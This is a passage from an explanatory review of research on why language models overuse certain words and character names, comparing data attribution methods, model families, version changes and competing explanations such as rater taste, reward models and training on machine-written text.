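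Removing a phrase from SFT data doesn't show how later training stages would affect its use. Murray and colleagues tracked three other habits through DPO and reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and some weaker, with no clear pattern, but none disappeared. A full test for a signature word would require changing the SFT data and then repeating all the later stages.

### Finding the examples when a search is not enough

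Researchers can find training examples that contain "Elias" or "I hope it is correct" with a text search. A preference for formal prose has no single word to search for, so they have to estimate which examples caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares three methods of doing this on a different kind of behaviour. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B became more likely to answer harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

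The first method, a probe, compares the model's internal activity on answers with and without the behaviour. It then looks for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differ in a similar way. The second estimates each pair's influence from how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. The third uses another language model to judge the toxicity of both answers in each pair.

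The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs from a set of 378,000 and repeated DPO. Using the probe's ranking reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than using either of the other rankings. When they removed fewer pairs, the other two methods sometimes did better. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced the behaviour by 78%. Running the probe on the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the parameter-based method and $500 for the language model.

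The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing all the answers by four of the 20 models that had written the data. To test whether Olmo inherited "Elara", researchers could likewise leave out each teacher model's answers in turn, retrain, and see which omission makes the name rare.

For style, methods based on a model's parameters may also work better than matching words. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers had a model continue sentences from books and tried to identify the training passages that had shaped its style. A parameter-based method did better than a standard word search. But the researchers didn't know which passages had actually influenced the model, so they assumed that those passages would be similar in style to the sentence's source, an assumption Goodfire's retraining experiments did not need.

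Deleting whole examples to study a word also removes everything else in them. Deleting the lighthouse stories from Olmo's training data would also remove some examples of gentle plots and old-fashioned villages. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a more precise way to study a sentence pattern. The researchers replaced the clause they were studying with another of about the same length, then compared how reward models scored the two versions.

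The same idea would work for names. Researchers could replace "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara" in Olmo's post-training stories with names drawn at random from novels, then repeat the training. If the three names became rare in the new model's stories, the original model must have learned them from the old examples. If the new model then overused one of the replacement names, that would be good evidence that training can make an arbitrary name a favourite. If it still overused "Elara", the habit would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

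## Why do favourite words differ between models and change between versions?

Few developers publish their training data as Ai2 does, but anyone can compare their models' outputs. The six explanations lead to different predictions about which models should share a favourite word and how quickly favourites should change, so researchers can test them on commercial models too.

### What each explanation predicts

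| Explanation | Which models should share favourites | How favourites should change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human text | Nearly all, because developers pretrain on much the same web text | Slowly, as the text collections grow |
| Human raters' taste | All, if the taste is general; otherwise clients of the same rating company | When the raters or their instructions change |
| Regional English | Clients whose raters live in the same places | When a rating company moves its work |
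| Reward models | Models from one developer | Suddenly, when the developer changes a reward |
| Sharpening | Models that ranked the alternatives in the same order before tuning | Suddenly, when a small shift puts another word in the lead |
| Machine-written text | Models that learned from one another's answers | Old favourites should survive in successors and students |

The prediction about rating companies is the hardest to check because developers rarely say which ones they hire. A favourite word shared by several models is weak evidence for any single cause, since common pretraining text, a general human taste and copying would all produce it. Differences between models and sudden changes between versions are more informative because fewer explanations predict them.

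### How much models differ

The main classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* identified which of five commercial chat models had written an answer with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A much simpler classifier using only single words and pairs of words still reached 85.5%. Claude's most typical phrases included "according to" and "based on", and it used "the" and "and" less often than the other four models. The study had no human baseline, so these phrases distinguish the models from one another but may not be signature words.

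Models also differ before tuning, though less in their vocabulary. The classifier identified four open base models 87.3% of the time and the tuned models from the same four families 96.3% of the time. When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, the figures fell to 68.3% and 88.9%. The base models' most typical words were ordinary ones such as "the" and "to". The comparison is rough because the base models continued web pages while the tuned models answered requests, but it suggests that much of the difference in word choice arises after pretraining.

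Models from one developer are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, accuracy was only 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) listed the words that each model overused most in 2,000 pieces of creative writing, and found that the lists were more alike within a model family than between families. Developers usually reuse training data and reward signals across a family, so the pattern fits several explanations.

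Models may pick up habits from other models' text, though the evidence is only suggestive. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on a large amount of machine-written text. When the classifier was trained without Phi-4's answers, it attributed most of them to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. When it was trained without DeepSeek's answers instead, it attributed 76% of them to Phi-4. These results don't show which model learned from which, or whether both learned from a third.

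### Different heroes for different models

Names allow a cleaner comparison, because a story rarely requires a particular one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) gave 20 models and variants the same task of writing a story around five pictograms, in English, Spanish, French and German. The table shows the three most common names in about 200 stories from each of eight models, and how many characters had each name.

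| Model | Developer | Most common names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | Elias (75), Elara (26), Elian (18) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | Tiber (68), Elara (42), Elias (20) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Alibaba | Elara (74), Leo (24), Barnaby (19) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Alibaba | Elara (48), Leo (20), Barnaby (10) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | Mira (19), Mara (9), Lina (8) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | Léo (13), Mira (11), Mara (8) |
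| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Leo (23), Elara (18), Elias (7) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | Elias (30), Liora (16), Lena (14) |

Models' favourite names vary only partly by developer. In the paper's counts, "Elara" leads in both Qwen models, which have the same top three names in the same order, and the two OpenAI models share "Mira" and "Mara". But "Elara", "Elias" and "Leo" recur across companies. Gemma's most common name is "Tiber", although the paper's background section gives the common summary that Gemma favours "Elara" and other models favour "Elias".

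These favourites mostly differ from the most popular baby names. In English, the models' five most common names were "Elara", "Tiber", "Leo", "Elias" and "Maya", whereas the top five in the American birth register for 2008 were Jacob, Michael, Ethan, Emma and Isabella. The two lists overlap only in French, where "Leo" leads both but accounts for 16.6% of the models' characters and 0.7% of births. Novelists choose names differently from parents, but the novels that Hamilton and Mimno examined hardly ever used "Elara" either.

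A model's favourite word also depends on the prompt. Gemma named 68 characters Tiber, 67 of them in English stories. When Paech and colleagues gave a smaller Gemma 3 model writing prompts from Reddit, its most overused word was "Elara". When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave some models the pictograms as an image instead of a list of words, Qwen 3.5 9B's uses of "Elara" fell from 48 to four. If two studies report different favourites for two models, the difference may therefore come from their prompts.

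### "Delve" fell, but the overuse grew

GPT-4o-mini used "delve" far less than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but it used the 21 focal words more often overall. In Juzek and Ward's counts, the four forms of "delve" fell from 218 to 42 occurrences per million words, while all 21 words together rose from about 1,100 to 4,246. Most of the increase came from the three forms of "underscore", but the total rose by half even without them. Fourteen of the 21 words became more common and seven less common.

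Juzek and Ward suggest that "delves" may have fallen between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI intervened or because raters reacted to the overuse. They add that their method could have contributed, because GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries that ChatGPT-3.5 had written. A smaller check with the full GPT-4o gave similar results. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the overuse of certain words in April 2024 and released GPT-4o-mini that July, so it had a motive to act, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The comparison leaves out the models released between the two, so we also can't tell whether the fall was sudden or happened in steps.

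*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) compared more versions by having 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek revise the same 2,000 abstracts from arXiv papers written before ChatGPT. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to releases of December 2025. The newer ones dropped "delve" and "intricate", but every model except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore". When asked for titles instead, newer models such as DeepSeek's and GPT-5 nano favoured "via" and "beyond". Both words began to exceed their expected rates in real arXiv titles in 2025.

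The same experiment suggests that developers' models are becoming more alike. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart four older models, one from each company, and did the same for four newer ones. They tested each set in six pairs and with all four models together. With their longer prompt and one type of classifier, average accuracy across these seven tests fell from 88% for the older models to 81% for the newer ones, though accuracy rose in two of the tests. Newer models also kept more of the original wording, so they may seem more alike partly because they change less. This also means that an experiment on revision may understate how often a model uses "intricate" when it writes from scratch.

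### Do the companies' favourites change together?

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found signs that different companies' models change their favourite words together. If each developer's own rewards determined its models' vocabulary, these changes should happen at different times. Lee analysed 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with the 5.3% expected from earlier trends, and the set of fast-rising words changed between 2025 and 2026.

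To see where the words came from, Lee had three OpenAI models, one Anthropic model and one Korean open model write 1,437 abstracts. The Korean model dates from late 2024 and used the words that peaked in real abstracts that year. The change in favourite words therefore seems to depend more on a model's generation than on the company that made it. The study covered only five models, with just one each from Anthropic and the Korean developer, so this pattern is worth investigating but not yet established.

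Models from different developers could change their favourite words together for the same reasons they share them, such as similar raters or training on one another's answers. The developers might also be reacting to the same public complaints.

In the English abstracts of the same Korean articles, the 2024 favourites became less common in 2026. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, suggests the same for model output. It scores 16 classes of expression, including "delve" and "tapestry", in emails, essays, chat and social media posts. The median model used six of these classes, including three of the best-known markers, no more often than humans in any kind of text where the benchmark scored them. Promotional words such as "elevate" got the maximum score in essays, meaning at least three times the human rate, but scored zero in emails, chat and social media posts.

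### Measurements and complaints about recent releases

For the newest models, most of the evidence is anecdotal. Wu and colleagues reviewed what researchers, developers and users had reported by 1 October 2026 about models from eight companies. Their sources include 28 discussions and personal reviews, and the table gives some examples.

| Model | What users reported | Why it is not a measurement |
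|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Denser wording than earlier GPT models | One post without full prompts or outputs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clearer prose and fewer habitual terms than Opus 5 | No complete prompt and output |
| Grok 4.7 | Recurrent vocabulary and long preambles | One comment in a single discussion thread |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Coined expressions and convoluted Chinese | A discussion with no count of how often they occur |
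| Kimi K3 | Fresher, less formulaic prose | The user had added instructions against stock phrases |

Developers' notes confirm that companies are working on wording, but they don't report how often models use particular words. OpenAI's note on stock terminology in GPT-6 Sol and Luna relies on selected examples. On its release page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic responds to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon. Anthropic also reports an improvement from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a ten-point scale, but that scale measures flattery and excessive agreement, not vocabulary.

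OpenAI's figures for "goblin" are a rare case of a developer tracking one word from one release to the next. Most of the complaints in the table could be accurate, but nobody can use them to tell whether a change was gradual or sudden.

### Why a falling word says little about its origin

Developers can train a model to stop overusing a word, whatever caused the overuse. Paech and colleagues built a method that adjusts a model only at the points where it was about to begin an unwanted expression. It removed about 90% of the expressions on their lists and kept writing quality within about 1% of the original. If OpenAI used a similar method to reduce "delve", the word's decline shows only that people had noticed the overuse.

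Suppression can also create new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 27B that had gone through this training. "Elara" dropped out of its three most common names, "Tiber" still led with 47 characters, and "Flora" entered in third place. When they instead told the ordinary Gemma to avoid its 20 most common names, "Hemlock" became the most common, with 44 characters. A new name in the next version of a model may therefore be a side effect of removing the old one. This explanation is less likely for "underscore". Removing "delves into" would not directly make room for it, because "underscore" competes with "highlight", while "delves into" competes with "explores".

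Raters can produce the same decline without any decision by the developer. Participants in Juzek and Ward's first experiment disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", and raters who feel the same way would teach the next model to avoid the word. A word can also become rarer in published papers before the models change, because authors react to its notoriety. Lee cites Geng and Trotta's earlier finding that "delve" became rarer in papers after people began to discuss it widely, while less notorious words kept becoming more common.

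Companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, three days after launch, to reduce repeated tool calls. Anyone who compared MiMo's word use before and after that date would have tested two models without knowing it. Geng and colleagues ran into a related problem with DeepSeek, whose own service offered only the latest version, so they had to run the older ones through Alibaba's cloud service.

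### Which explanations the variation helps

This variation is evidence against the frequency account. "Underscore" became 75 times as common between two OpenAI models, and the web can't have changed that much in the same period. Models that different developers pretrain on similar text also favour different names. The register account fits the variation slightly better, because the words that replace old favourites in abstracts are usually formal too, as we would expect if models draw them from the same kind of prose.

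A general human taste for formal writing would explain why different companies' models overuse similar words, and why the focal words as a group became more common while "delve" declined. It doesn't predict which formal word models will overuse next, so the variation is compatible with this explanation but gives it little extra support.

"Delves" was much rarer in the model that OpenAI released four months after Remotasks closed in Nigeria and Kenya, which gives some apparent support to the regional explanation. But people were also mocking "delve" by then, which could also explain the drop. Most of the other focal words had become more common, although they should have become rarer if African raters had been the source of the whole vocabulary. The variation is therefore evidence against the regional explanation for the focal words as a group, but the explanation could still be right for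 "delve".

Sudden changes in the favourite words of one company's models support the reward model explanation, and "goblin" is the clearest example. When the favourite words of several companies' models change in the same way, the change is harder to explain by each company's separate reward model, unless those reward models share biases.

The names support the sharpening explanation most, since a small difference between two models or two prompts can make a different name the most likely choice. That would explain why "Elara" is so easily replaced by "Tiber" or "Leo". Sharpening explains less about the focal words, on which different companies' models agree more than they would if small random differences determined the favourites.

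Training on machine-written text can explain why the same names recur in different companies' models, and perhaps why the Korean model uses the same words as its contemporaries. The decline of "delves" is evidence against simple copying, because a model trained on ChatGPT-3.5's answers should have inherited the word. Developers may have filtered it out, or replaced those answers with a newer model's. If they replaced the answers, copying would change favourite words as well as preserve them, because each new generation of models would pick up the favourites of the latest model whose answers it was trained on.
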